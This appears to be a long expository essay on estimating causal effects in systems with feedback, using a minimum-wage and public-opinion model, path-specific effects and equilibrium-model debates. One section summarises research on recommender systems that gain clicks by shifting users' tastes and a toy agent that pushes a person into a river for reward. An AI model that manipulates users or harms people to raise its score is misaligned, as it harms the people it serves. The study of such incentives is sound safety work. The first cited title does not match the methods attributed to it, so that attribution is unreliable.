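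Effects at long horizons are also the hardest to estimate. *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent* (2026) traces the two common methods, vector autoregressions (VARs) and local projections, to Sims (1980) and Jordà (2005). A VAR estimates how each variable depends on recent values of all the variables, as in the two wage equations, and then applies the equations repeatedly. A local projection regresses the outcome several years ahead directly on today's shock. Local projections have less bias than VARs but much more variance at intermediate and long horizons.

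A VAR's bias can grow at longer horizons because the model extrapolates the rate at which effects fade. According to *Local Projections or VARs?* (2025), the bias at long horizons can be several times the standard error, and it also affects cumulative responses. In the wage model, suppose a researcher estimates that 60 percent of a wage departure carries over, rather than the correct 50 percent. The predicted effect after one year is still 25 cents, but the predicted long-run effect of a fixed wish rises from 50 cents to 62.5 cents (0.25/0.4).

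### Pushing preferences and pulling them towards a target

*A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time* (Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues, 2024) defines two operations on a VAR that allow a gradual transition between the lasting push and the fixed wish, although these look like different kinds of intervention. Both operations begin at a given date and continue indefinitely.

An additive intervention adds a constant F to a variable's equation every period, as a government might add 300 euros a year to each household's tax bill. The lasting push is of this kind. Its effect k periods after the start is

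(Φ₀ + Φ₁ + … + Φₖ)F

where the matrix Φₗ contains the impulse responses l periods after a shock. The formula says in general what the wage example showed: the effect of a lasting push is a cumulative impulse response.

A forcing intervention adds F times the gap between a target and the variable's current value. Cinquini and colleagues have in mind something like a central bank steering an interest rate. For preferences, we can imagine a campaign that works harder the further the public is from wanting $11. With a target of 1, the equation becomes

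p(t) = 0.5p(t−1) + a·y(t−1) + u(t) + F(1 − p(t))

The current wish p(t) now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and dividing by 1 + F gives

p(t) = [0.5p(t−1) + a·y(t−1) + u(t) + F] / (1 + F)

So the force also weakens everything else that acts on preferences. In the damping case, the public's reaction to the wage shrinks from −0.25 to −0.125 when F = 1 and to about −0.02 when F = 10. As F grows without limit, the reaction disappears and p(t) becomes 1, which is the hard intervention.

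For any finite F, the public stops short of the target. In the damping case, p settles at F/(F + 0.625), which is 0.62 for F = 1 and 0.94 for F = 10, and the wage rises by half as much. The F needed to get close to the target depends on what opposes it. In a simulated loan market that Cinquini and colleagues use, F = 1 closes about 95 percent of the gap, because an applicant's expertise keeps 95 percent of its value from one period to the next and nothing feeds back on it.

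A forcing intervention has no effect at F = 0, the free end of the scale, so producing an effect there also requires the additive push. If the campaign adds 50 cents every year and also pulls the public towards $11 with force F, the long-run rise in the wage, in cents, is as follows:

| Force F | a = −0.25 | a = 0 | a = +0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 67 |
| 1 | 46 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
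| Without limit | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The total effect is at the top and the controlled effect at the bottom. Most real attempts to change opinion probably fall between them. A party that advertises more when it notices support slipping is exerting some force, so the effect of its campaign on policy would be neither the total effect nor the controlled effect.

An additive push moves every public by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same, whereas forcing makes publics more alike because it divides the outside influences by 1 + F. In a related continuous-time model, Beretta finds that the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/F when the force is strong.

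### From time series to an equilibrium model

It is tempting to conclude that a static model can always stand in for a dated one, as long as only the resting state matters. Janzing, Rubenstein and Schölkopf (2018), in *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series*, show that this fails in a very simple case. One variable, X, affects another, Y, with a delay and without feedback:

X(t+1) = αX(t) + noise

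Y(t+1) = βX(t) + γY(t) + noise

Holding X one unit higher permanently raises Y by β/(1 − γ). A regression of Y on X at the same date gives a slope of αβ/(1 − αγ). Y does not affect X and nothing confounds the two, so in a static causal model with an arrow from X to Y, these two numbers would have to be equal, but they generally are not.

The wage model with a = 0 has this form once we allow for random changes in the wage. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, the true long-run effect is 0.5 and the regression slope is 0.17. A researcher comparing this year's wages with this year's opinion would find about a third of the true long-run effect, even though there is no feedback to cause simultaneity bias. If each year's opinion were unrelated to the previous year's (α = 0), the slope would be zero.

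The mismatch arises because the regression uses preferences from one year, while the intervention sets them in all years. Janzing and colleagues fix it by replacing X with a weighted sum of its past values. In the wage example, the weights are 0.25 for last year's wish, 0.125 for the year before, and so on, which add up to 0.5. Regressing the wage on this sum gives a slope of 1. Holding the wish a dollar higher forever raises the sum by 50 cents, so the regression predicts a 50-cent rise in the wage, which matches the effect of the intervention.

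Cinquini and colleagues average both variables over a long period instead. They start from any stable VAR with k lags,

X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + … + AₖX(t−k) + u(t)

where X(t) is a list of variables with mean zero and each A is a matrix of coefficients. Stable means that the effects of any shock die out. They then form the scaled average

Z(t) = [X(1) + … + X(t)] / √t

and prove that, as t grows, the distribution of Z approaches that of the static model

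X = (A₁ + … + Aₖ)X + ũ

where ũ is normally distributed with the same covariances as u(t). The static model has the same causal graph as the VAR. An additive or forcing intervention also has the same result whether the analyst applies it to the VAR and waits or applies it to the static model directly, provided that the VAR remains stable.

The proof uses the cumulative response. Each shock affects later periods, and a long enough average includes almost all of its effect, so each shock has weight Φ₀ + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + …, which equals (I − A₁ − … − Aₖ)⁻¹. The same matrix solves the static model. The static model adds together arrows from different dates, so it may contain loops even though the dated model has none. For the wage model, the static model gives the same resting equations as before.

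Averaging corrects the mismatch of dates but not simultaneity bias. If equally large random shocks hit both wage equations and a = −0.25, a regression on long averages has a slope of zero, as in the static damping case. But with yearly data, regressing this year's wage on last year's wage and last year's wish recovers the coefficients 0.5 and 0.25, and hence b = 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, whatever the value of a.

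That works only if the shocks to the wage are unrelated from year to year and the data are frequent enough. A business lobby that gains strength over a decade would violate the first condition. An annual survey would violate the second if legislators and voters react to each other within months, because the loop would then reappear within a single year. Saha and colleagues recommend static cyclic models for data like these, which are collected less often than the fastest feedback occurs.

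### How well the method recovers known effects

Cinquini and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems in which they could calculate the true effect of an intervention. One was the loan market, which has seven variables and no loops between them, and the other had two variables in a feedback loop. The table gives the average percentage error in the predicted effect ten periods ahead.

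| System | Observations | Additive | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan market | 100 | 0.83 | 5.80 |
| Loan market | 1,000 | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Two-variable loop | 100 | 2.19 | 0.26 |
| Two-variable loop | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The errors are small, but VARs generated the data in both systems, and the researchers knew the causal graph. The test therefore shows that the estimates are accurate if the model is right. One-period predictions for the loan market had no error, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the credit score takes at least three periods to respond.

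They also used real population data from 50 high-income countries over 32 years. For forecasts five years ahead, the VAR's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.014 for the best of three machine-learning methods. The VAR predicted that extra births equal to 0.4 percent of the population each year would lower the average age, and would lower it more in Japan than in Chile. No country has tried this, so nobody can check the prediction the way they checked the simulations.

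Linearity may be the most serious restriction for politics. A legislature that acts only when public demand crosses a threshold is a nonlinear system with loops, and Beretta reports that the link between dated and static models is still unproved for such systems.

### Why holding a variable can destabilise a system

In a VAR, an additive intervention changes only the constant term, so shocks fade exactly as they did before. Forcing changes the coefficients, and a system that was stable may stop being so. Cinquini and colleagues' two-variable loop is an example:

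X₁(t) = −0.71X₂(t−1) + noise

X₂(t) = 0.71X₁(t−1) + 1.41X₂(t−1) + noise

By itself, X₂ would grow by 41 percent each period. X₁ prevents this by moving against it, as a cart moves to balance an upright pole. Pulling X₁ towards a fixed value weakens that response. Instability begins at F = 0.21, and at F = 1 disturbances grow by about 21 percent each period. Pulling X₂ towards a target does not cause instability at any strength, and the accuracy test used this intervention.

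Forcing can't destabilise a stable VAR whose only loops run from a variable to itself. Additive pushes are guaranteed to preserve stability only in linear systems. Beretta gives the example of a variable that is pulled back to its usual level with constant strength, however far away it is. A push stronger than that pull drives the variable away for ever.

The wage model is safe under both operations because a departure in the wage fades if preferences stay put. Suppose instead that unions and employers treat each raise as the starting point for the next, so that a departure would grow by 10 percent a year if the public didn't resist:

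y(t) = 1.1y(t−1) + 0.25p(t−1)

If the public resists strongly, with a = −0.5, the system is stable, and a lasting push of 50 cents a year raises the wage by $1.67 in the long run. The public ends up wanting 67 cents less than it did before the push, because the wage has risen so much.

If the public's wish stays a dollar higher whatever happens, the wage rises without limit because nothing restrains it. A forcing intervention has the same result once F exceeds 0.75. The resting equation, y = 1.1y + 0.25p, still has a solution, y = −2.5p, which implies that a public that permanently wants a dollar more gets $2.50 less. An analyst who had only the static model might report this $2.50 drop as the controlled effect. The total effect here is $1.67 and there is no long-run controlled effect, whereas in the static loop with a gain of 1 only the controlled effect existed.

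## Blocking only the path from outcomes back to preferences

In the dated wage model, the public's preferences this year depend on last year's wage and on its preferences last year. Fixing later preferences cuts both links, although only the link from the wage is part of the feedback loop. To remove only the feedback, an analyst has to block the link from the wage to later preferences and keep the link from earlier preferences to later ones.

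The difference is large even in this small model. Suppose the public wants one extra dollar in year 0 only. The table shows how many cents this adds to the wage in each of the next four years, and in total over all years.

| Later preferences | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on their old path | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 50 |
| Persist, but do not react to the change in the wage | 25 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 100 |
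| Run freely, a = −0.25 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 80 |
| Run freely, a = +0.25 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 16 | 133 |

If later preferences stay on their old path, the legislature responds once to the extra dollar the public wants, raising the wage by 25 cents. Half of any rise carries over to the next year, so the yearly effects add up to 50 cents. If only the wage's effect on preferences is blocked, half of the public's extra demand also carries over each year. The public then wants a total of $2 more over the years (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and the wage total doubles to $1. Letting the public react to the wage as well lowers that total by 20 cents in the damping case and raises it by 33 cents in the amplifying case.

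Holding preferences fixed also removes their natural persistence, and an analyst who overlooks this can get the sign of the feedback wrong. In the damping case, the total effect is 80 cents and the effect with later preferences held on their old path is 50 cents. Persistence adds 50 cents and the public's reaction to the wage subtracts 20, which accounts for the 30-cent difference. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to feedback would wrongly conclude that the public responds to a raise by asking for more.

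This difference does not appear in the static model, where blocking the public's reaction to the wage and fixing its wish a dollar higher both have an effect of b, or 50 cents. A lasting dollar of demand in that model already includes, by definition, the persistence of preferences.

### How to block one arrow

The effect in the second row of the table is path-specific. Pearl defines such effects by altering the equations instead of fixing variables. The analyst first runs the model without the push and records the value of every variable. In each equation that a blocked arrow enters, the analyst then replaces the variable at the start of that arrow with its recorded value. Finally, the analyst applies the push to the altered model. The path-specific effect is the resulting outcome minus the recorded one.

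In the wage model, only the public's equation changes:

p(t) = 0.5p(t−1) + a·y\*(t−1) + u(t)

Here y\* is the recorded wage, the one the state would have had without the push. The legislature's equation still uses the actual wage y.

This differs slightly from setting a to zero. Suppose a recession would lower the wage in year 3 with or without the push. The public would not react to that cut if a were zero, but under Pearl's definition it does, because the cut is part of the recorded path. In a linear model, the effect of the push is the same either way, because the reaction to the recession appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, but in a nonlinear model it may not cancel.

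Blocking the arrow first matters in year 3. That year's wage depends on the wage and the wish of year 2. The year-2 wage takes its value with the push, but the year-2 wish has a mixed origin, because it comes from the year-1 wish with the push and the year-1 wage without it:

y₃( y₂(push), p₂( p₁(push), y₁(no push) ) )

This is a nested counterfactual because it uses one hypothetical value, the wage without the push, inside another hypothetical in which the push took place. In the damping case, the mixture leaves the year-2 wish 25 cents above its old path, compared with 18.75 cents when nothing is held fixed. The year-3 wage is then 18.75 cents higher instead of 17.2.

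For longer chains, *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) gives a rule that works backwards from the outcome. Each direct cause that acts through a blocked arrow takes the value it would have had without the push. For each direct cause that acts through an open arrow, the analyst applies the same rule again, until every chain ends at the push or at a recorded value. In Shpitser's example of HIV therapy over two months, doctors may want to know how much of the therapy's effect on survival comes from patients failing to take the drugs, apart from the direct effect of the drugs' toxicity.

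### Controlled and natural direct effects

The best-known path-specific effect, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect, includes only the direct arrow from cause to outcome. The variables in between keep the values they would have had if the cause had not changed. These values can differ from case to case, whereas the controlled direct effect uses the same stated values for everybody.

The earlier example, in which a legislature adds a dollar only if the public wants $11 both at first and later, shows how far the two can differ. As before, a public that wants $11 at first still wants it later. Suppose now that if the public wanted $10 at first, it would come to want $11 later in 40 percent of states and would still want $10 in the other 60 percent.

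The controlled effect is again zero or a dollar, depending on whether the analyst sets later wishes at $10 or $11. For the natural effect, each state keeps the later wish it would have had:

E[Y(11, P₂(10))] − E[Y(10, P₂(10))] = 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $0 = 40 cents

E is the average over states, and P₂(10) is what a state's public would want later if it wanted $10 at first. Pearl shows that in simple models the natural effect is always an average of the controlled effects, each weighted by how often its later value would have occurred without the change.

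The total effect is $1, but the remaining 60 cents are not an indirect effect in Pearl's sense. To calculate the natural indirect effect, we keep the early wish at $10 and change only the later wish, to what it would have been if the early wish had been $11. This legislature then does nothing, so the indirect effect is zero. The 60 cents arise only when both wishes change together. In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

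Pearl wants the natural effect for a practical reason. A manufacturer that plans to remove the headaches caused by its drug needs to know how well the drug would then work among patients who still take aspirin for other reasons. A controlled effect does not measure this, because it fixes the same dose of aspirin for every patient. Pearl also mentions a firm that is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. Blocking the arrow from the wage to opinion is similar, because the wage changes but the public behaves as if it had not.

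### Why experiments cannot reveal the effect

An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the available data determine its value. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows which path-specific effects are identifiable when a researcher can run unlimited experiments, setting any combination of observed variables to any values. The result applies to graphs without loops, including the graph of the dated wage model.

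The effect is not identifiable if some variable W, other than the cause itself, lies on an open path from the cause to the outcome and also has a blocked path to the outcome. Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness", because along the open path it must take the value it would have if the cause had changed, and along the blocked path the value it would have if the cause had not. If there is no such variable, and no hidden factor affects two of the variables in the graph, the effect is identifiable.

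In their medical example, the drug AZT causes pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. A researcher can find the effect of AZT on survival with the path through painkillers blocked, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The researcher can't find the effect with the path through antibiotics blocked, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness.

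In the wage model, the witness is the year-1 wage. The push raises this wage, and half of the rise carries over into later wages along an open path. The rise also affects later preferences along the blocked path. In a close medical parallel from Shpitser, the effect that runs through drug-taking alone is no longer identifiable if how well patients take their drugs in the first month affects toxicity in the second.

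Avin and colleagues prove the result by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects. The wage version of their construction has three equally common kinds of state, and a push to preferences may or may not produce an early raise.

| Kind of state | First model: raise without push | First model: raise with push | Second model: raise without push | Second model: raise with push |
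|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | no |

The final wage is high if the legislature granted an early raise, or if the public has seen one and asks for more. Otherwise it is high half the time, by chance. In both models, a third of states get an early raise without the push and two thirds get one with it, and the share with a high final wage rises from 67 to 83 percent. Experiments that impose raises or opinions also give identical results in the two models, because the models differ only in which states respond to the push.

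If the public sees only the raise that its state would have had without the push, the final wage is certain to be high when the state grants a raise in at least one of the two conditions. In the first model every state does, so the share rises to 100 percent and the path-specific effect is 33 percentage points. In the second model kind C never grants a raise, so the share is 83 percent and the effect is 17 points. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to observe the same state both with and without the push.

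The effect with later preferences on their old path has the same problem, since the year-1 wage is again a witness.

### What further assumptions can achieve

Avin and colleagues note that linear models don't have this problem. If the push adds 25 cents to the year-1 wage in every state, subtracting 25 cents gives the wage each state would have had without it. The regressions that recover the coefficients of the dated model are then enough to calculate the $1 in the table. This doesn't work for a legislature with a threshold, because the push changes the wage in some states and not in others.

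For nonlinear systems without a recanting witness, the usual assumption is "cross-world" independence. Suppose legislatures in half of the states respond to sustained demand only, and the rest don't respond at all. A researcher can learn that proportion by setting both wishes to $11, and can learn from an undisturbed sample that 40 percent of publics would want $11 later anyway. Neither result shows how many states are in both groups. If membership in one group is independent of membership in the other, the natural direct effect is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 cents. Without that assumption, it could range from zero, if the responsive legislatures are all in the other 60 percent of states, to 40 cents, if they include all of the 40 percent. Robins and colleagues' general bounds for yes-or-no variables give the same range.

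Robins and colleagues also show that the assumption can be false even when no experiment on the variables in the graph would reveal it. In their example, a trial randomly assigns a drug against river blindness and gives participants access to a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial can buy the drug but have no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept any treatment. Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes the drug but not how they fare on it. Inside the trial, it affects who accepts the clinic's help but not who gets the drug. So taking the drug and losing sight have no hidden common cause in either group. Yet the people who would take the drug outside the trial are the ones who would benefit most from the clinic inside it, which violates the assumption. Randomly assigning both the drug and access to the trial would not expose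 the violation.

When there is a recanting witness, independence between different variables is not enough, even if it holds. We also need to know how a single variable, the early raise, would turn out in the same state under both of two conditions. Without that information, the answer in the three-kinds example could be anywhere from 17 to 33 points. Treating the two conditions as independent gives 22 points, but independence seems implausible, since a state that would raise the wage anyway is probably more likely than others to raise it after a push. It would be more natural to assume that no legislature withholds a raise because the public wants more. That assumption excludes kind A in the first model, so the answer must be 17 points.

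A modeller can avoid the difficulty by running a simulated state twice with the same outside factors. The table at the start of this section requires only these two runs. The result is only as accurate as the simulated equations.

Robins and colleagues prefer to replace the nested counterfactual with an experiment that someone could one day run. They split the cause into parts. For example, smoking exposes people to nicotine and other substances. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances do not affect blood pressure. The effect of smoking that bypasses blood pressure is then the effect of smoking nicotine-free cigarettes. Researchers can estimate this effect from ordinary smokers and non-smokers under suitable assumptions, and a trial can check the estimate once such cigarettes exist.

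For the wage, the obvious split is between the wage that employers pay and the wage that the public hears about. If the two could differ, an experimenter could raise the wage paid without changing the wage reported. This works only if news of the wage affects nothing but public opinion, but legislators read the news too. The experimenter must also choose which figure to report. Under Pearl's definition, it should be the wage that each state would have had without the push, which nobody knows once the push has happened. Reporting $10 everywhere is a clear experiment, but it answers a slightly different question. Robins and colleagues prove that their approach and nested counterfactuals stay closely linked except where there is a recanting witness, such as the year-1 wage.

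### A recommender with its path through preferences blocked

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this method to train a simulated recommender system that gains nothing by changing what its users like. The system's action is the cause, clicks are the outcome, and the blocked path runs through users' preferences. In the wage model, by contrast, preferences are the cause and the blocked path runs through the wage.

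The simulation comes from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the system receives a sample of users and picks an article type for each. The chance of a click equals the user's current interest in that type. When a user clicks, users of the same type become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples. By assumption, users also become more interested in whatever the system shows them.

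The systems are small neural networks that learn from clicks over 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, the training procedure replaces the worst-scoring systems with copies of the best. A system can therefore do well by predicting tastes, but also by making tastes easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that decides which systems are copied. The new score estimates how many clicks a system would get if users' tastes had developed without its influence. They tried three ways of filling in those tastes:

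- keeping every user's tastes as they were at the start
- simulating how tastes would develop if recommendations were random
- assuming that each user type's favourite kind of article becomes slightly more popular with it at every step

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three reduced the drift in tastes by the end of training, compared with the ordinary score. Simulated random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy was about the same as before. Loyalty also changed about as much as before, which Farquhar and colleagues intended because they considered it legitimate to earn loyalty through good service. The extra calculations increased training time by less than 15 percent.

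Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves systems between groups of users at every step, did worse over the full run. It limited drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually it made the systems more accurate, and users' tastes drifted further.

Tastes also drifted when recommendations were random. The new score blocks the path from recommendations to tastes only when it evaluates a system. The path stays open in the simulated world, so users still grow fonder of what they see. An accurate system repeatedly shows them the same topics, which speeds up the drift even if the drift doesn't raise the system's score. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if unintended influence does little harm, a property they call stability. The simulation's design rules this property out. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a real feed changes its users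 in this way.

A system trained like this still responds to preferences that change for other reasons. In a smaller test, an agent earns a reward of 1 for taking a long path to an ice cream and 10 for taking a short one, but a person stands on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent scored as if the person stays put takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person happens to fall in.

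Farquhar and colleagues could calculate these scores only because they had a simulation. Over several steps, a variable such as loyalty affects both later clicks and later tastes, which makes it a recanting witness. (Their summary of the theorem by Avin and colleagues has one negation too many, but they apply it correctly.)

The results do not measure how much recommendations respond to what users want. To measure that, the modeller would have to assign the roles as in the wage model, by shifting users' tastes, letting later tastes develop as if recommendations had not changed in response, and recording how much the recommendations did change.

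### When the graph does not show the timing

All of this assumes that the researcher knows which year's wish affects which year's wage. Often experts can say only that preferences affect policy and policy affects preferences. A summary causal graph records this kind of knowledge. It has one node for each variable's whole history, and an arrow from one node to another if any past or present value of the first directly affects a value of the second. For the wage model, it has arrows in both directions between preferences and the wage, and an arrow from each to itself.

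For linear systems without hidden common causes, Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Identifiability of Direct Effects from Summary Causal Graphs*, determine exactly which direct effects can be identified from such a graph. The direct effect of last year's wish on this year's wage, 0.25 in the model, is not among them, because the graph leaves open whether this year's wish affects this year's wage or the reverse. If the wish affects the wage, the researcher has to control for this year's wish to isolate the effect of last year's, which persists into it. If the wage affects the wish, controlling for this year's wish would bias the estimate, so no regression is right in both cases.

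The trouble here arises because preferences persist. If people's wishes did not carry over from year to year, the effect of last year's wish would be identifiable by the criterion despite the feedback loop, but an effect within the same year would not.

Nonlinear systems are harder. Ferreira and Assaad (2024), in *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, prove that a controlled direct effect is identifiable if the outcome is in no loop with another variable and shares no hidden cause with any variable that affects it. If the outcome is in such a loop, as the wage is, controlling for other variables cannot identify the effect, even without hidden causes, though other methods might. Their conditions for natural direct effects are stricter and also exclude loops between the cause and other variables. Ferreira and Assaad leave path-specific effects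 in summary graphs to future work.

Knowing the timing can rule out one of the two possibilities. If a legislature sets each year's wage before that year's opinion forms, using only the previous year's polls, then this year's wish cannot affect this year's wage, and there is no need to control for it. In the linear model without hidden common causes, the earlier regression on last year's values then gives the correct value of 0.25.

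## Systems that undo the change

In the linear wage models so far, a lasting push to preferences permanently changed the wage whenever the wage settled. Some systems instead remove the whole effect, so the total effect is zero in the long run even if the controlled effect is large.

### A piston and a bathtub

A cylinder of gas closed by a piston behaves this way, as Weinberger explains in *Intervening and Letting Go*. The gas obeys the law

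pressure × volume = k × temperature

where k is a constant. Suppose a pin holds the piston in place and someone raises the absolute temperature by 10 percent. The volume cannot change, so the pressure rises by 10 percent. Without the pin, the pressure also rises at first, but it pushes the piston up and the gas expands. The piston comes to rest when the pressure again just supports the weight on top. The volume is then 10 percent larger and the pressure is back where it started. So temperature has a controlled effect on pressure if the volume stays fixed, but no total effect in the long run.

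The two set-ups have different causal models. With the pin in, temperature and volume determine the pressure. With the pin out, the weight determines the long-run pressure, and pressure and temperature together determine the volume. Weinberger derives both models by a method Herbert Simon proposed in 1953, in which a variable's causes are the variables one has to solve for before it. Both models use the same gas law, but the pin adds an equation that fixes the volume, and the weight adds one that fixes the pressure.

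*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) studies a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water rises as long as more flows in than out. Pressure at the drain is proportional to the depth of the water and to gravity, and the outflow is proportional to the pressure and to the size of the drain. In an invented example, 10 litres a minute flow in and the water settles at 20 cm.

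| Change | Outflow at first (litres a minute) | Outflow in the long run | Depth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 cm |
| Drain twice as large | 20 | 10 | 10 cm |
| Gravity a sixth as strong, as on the Moon | 1.7 | 10 | 120 cm |
| Inflow twice as large | 10 | 20 | 40 cm |
| Drain twice as large, depth held at 20 cm | 20 | 20 | 20 cm |

The water level is steady only when outflow equals inflow, so neither the drain nor gravity affects the outflow in the long run. To hold the depth at 20 cm after enlarging the drain, someone would need a hose that adds another 10 litres a minute. The larger drain would then double the outflow permanently.

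Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, call this behaviour perfect adaptation. A variable responds at first to a lasting change but returns to its original value as the system settles. In the wage model, by contrast, the effect of a one-off dollar of demand faded because the extra demand had ended.

### Dash's case against equilibrium models

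In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) asks whether it matters if an analyst lets a system settle before or after holding one of its variables fixed. Analysts often build a model from a system that has already settled and then apply a hard intervention to that model. This shortcut would be harmless if both orders always gave the same model, but a real intervention disturbs the system, which then has to settle again under the new conditions. It is safer to apply the intervention to the equations of motion first and then work out the equilibrium.

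The model of the free piston gives the wrong result when a pin holds the volume fixed. A hard intervention on the volume deletes the arrows into volume and leaves the others in place, so in the model the weight still determines the pressure. The model therefore predicts that heating the gas would not change the pressure, when in fact the pressure would rise by 10 percent.

Dash's other example, in which someone wants to lower the piston, has a worse result. In the equilibrium model, more force on the underside of the piston means more pressure and therefore less volume, so pushing up from below should lower the piston. Dash imagines a movable stage that applies a fixed upward force. If the force exceeds the weight, the piston accelerates out of the cylinder and its height "grows without bound". Dash asks readers to imagine that the variable was the level of cancer in a group of patients instead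 of the piston's height.

The equations of motion show in advance whether fixing a variable could destabilise a system. A variable can settle only if it affects its own rate of change, directly or through other variables. The height of the piston does this through the pressure and the force on the underside, so if that force is fixed, the height can no longer settle. Dash proves that every system in a broad class with such indirect feedback contains variables that cannot be fixed without destabilising it.

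Dash also simulated the bathtub and ran a standard causal discovery algorithm on the results, using 10,000 simulated tubs at each of 29 measurement times and repeating the procedure 50 times. In this simulation, pressure adjusts fastest, then outflow, then depth. As the delay before measurement increased, the algorithm found four different graphs in the order Dash had predicted, although at delays from 20 to 750 time steps it never recovered any of the four exactly. In the last graph, inflow affects outflow, outflow affects pressure, pressure affects depth, and depth affects nothing. An analyst with only these late data would conclude that holding the depth fixed cannot change the outflow, but the hose example shows that it can.

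### Holding and letting go

Weinberger accepts these results but not Dash's conclusion that the equilibrium models are at fault. Inserting the pin and removing it are different physical acts that bring the gas to different equilibria. A hard intervention holds a variable fixed indefinitely, whereas a shock disturbs it and then leaves it alone. So there was no reason to expect that holding a variable fixed and letting the system settle would give the same result in either order.

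The dispute is over the manipulation postulate, a rule that Dash and Marek Druzdzel proposed in 2001. Under this rule, intervening on a variable may remove arrows into that variable but may not change any others. The free-piston model violates the rule because inserting the pin creates an arrow from volume to pressure. Weinberger replies that the pinned model also fails when someone pulls the pin out, because it cannot predict that pressure will then affect volume. The standard notation can represent holding a variable fixed but not releasing it, so only the free-piston model can violate the rule. Weinberger considers it arbitrary to reject a model for that reason.

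The symmetry is incomplete, because the pinned model makes no prediction about removing the pin, while the free-piston model makes a definite but wrong prediction about inserting it. An analyst with only equilibrium data also has no warning of this error, because the data do not show the feedback that keeps the piston in place. Weinberger concedes that this is a practical limitation and recommends using the equations of motion to identify variables that should not be fixed.

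Weinberger also admits that it is hard to name an act that indisputably changes only the pressure of the free gas. Adding weight raises the pressure by first reducing the volume. The defence of the model therefore rests instead on the argument that the weight alone determines the long-run pressure, and that at that pressure the volume still depends on temperature. Weinberger leaves open whether setting the pressure this way is as good as an ordinary intervention on it.

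Blom and colleagues trace the problem to a different step, in which the analyst discards the equilibrium equations and keeps only a graph of the variables. That graph shows which variables are statistically independent but is not a reliable guide to interventions. If the analyst keeps the equations and records which one the intervention replaces, holding and settling give the same result in either order. In the bathtub, the hose replaces the requirement that the tap's inflow equal the drain's outflow, and the remaining equations correctly give an outflow of 20 litres. If instead a pump fixed the outflow at 12 litres while the tap supplied 10, the equations would have no solution, and the water level in the model would fall without limit. Statisticians are still developing better graphs for such systems, for example in *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding*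 (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2026).

Dash and Weinberger would make the same prediction for every piston if they had its equations of motion. Weinberger seems right that both models are legitimate for measuring responsiveness, since the pinned one gives a controlled effect and the free one a total effect. Dash's warning still applies, though, to anyone who wants the controlled effect but has data only from a system that was free to move.

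### Why some regulators leave a residue

A regulator may cancel only part of a disturbance. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger 2025) discusses the Watt governor, which regulates steam engines with two balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and open the valve.

The governor can't keep the engine at quite a constant speed, although textbooks commonly say it does. A heavier load requires more steam, and the valve stays further open only if the arms stay lower, which happens only if the engine runs slower. Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the current deviation. A car's cruise control also uses integral control, which adds up past deviations. Its correction keeps growing as long as any deviation remains, so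 the car returns to exactly the chosen speed.

In the long run, the governor matches the steam's force exactly to the load, much as the bathtub matches outflow to inflow. It can do this only if the engine's speed is free to change. Weinberger concludes that this kind of control requires not intervening on certain variables, although writers on causation often treat intervention and control as the same thing.

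### A persuader who brings the wage back

The same structure can arise when someone uses public opinion to regulate a policy. Suppose an employers' association wants the minimum wage to return to its old level and can influence it only by persuading the public. Let y, p, u and m be measured in dollars from their old values:

y = 0.5p

p = u + m

next period's m = m − 0.4y

As before, y is the legal wage, p is the wage the public wants, and u is everything else that affects p. The association's effect on p is m. Each period, the association lowers m by 40 cents for each dollar the legal wage is above its old level. The association has a target for the wage and changes preferences to reach it, whereas a forcing intervention would pull preferences themselves towards a target.

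If u rises by a dollar and stays there, the wage goes up by 50 cents, so the association lowers m by 20 cents. The public then wants only 80 cents more than before, and the extra wage falls to 40 cents. A deviation of y becomes y − 0.5 × 0.4y = 0.8y in the next period, so a fifth of what remains disappears each period. The table compares this with a hard intervention that holds p at 1. Amounts in the table are in cents.

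| Period | Extra wage, p free | m, p free | Extra wage, p held at 1 | m, p held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | −20 | 50 | −20 |
| 2 | 32 | −36 | 50 | −40 |
| 5 | 16 | −67 | 50 | −100 |
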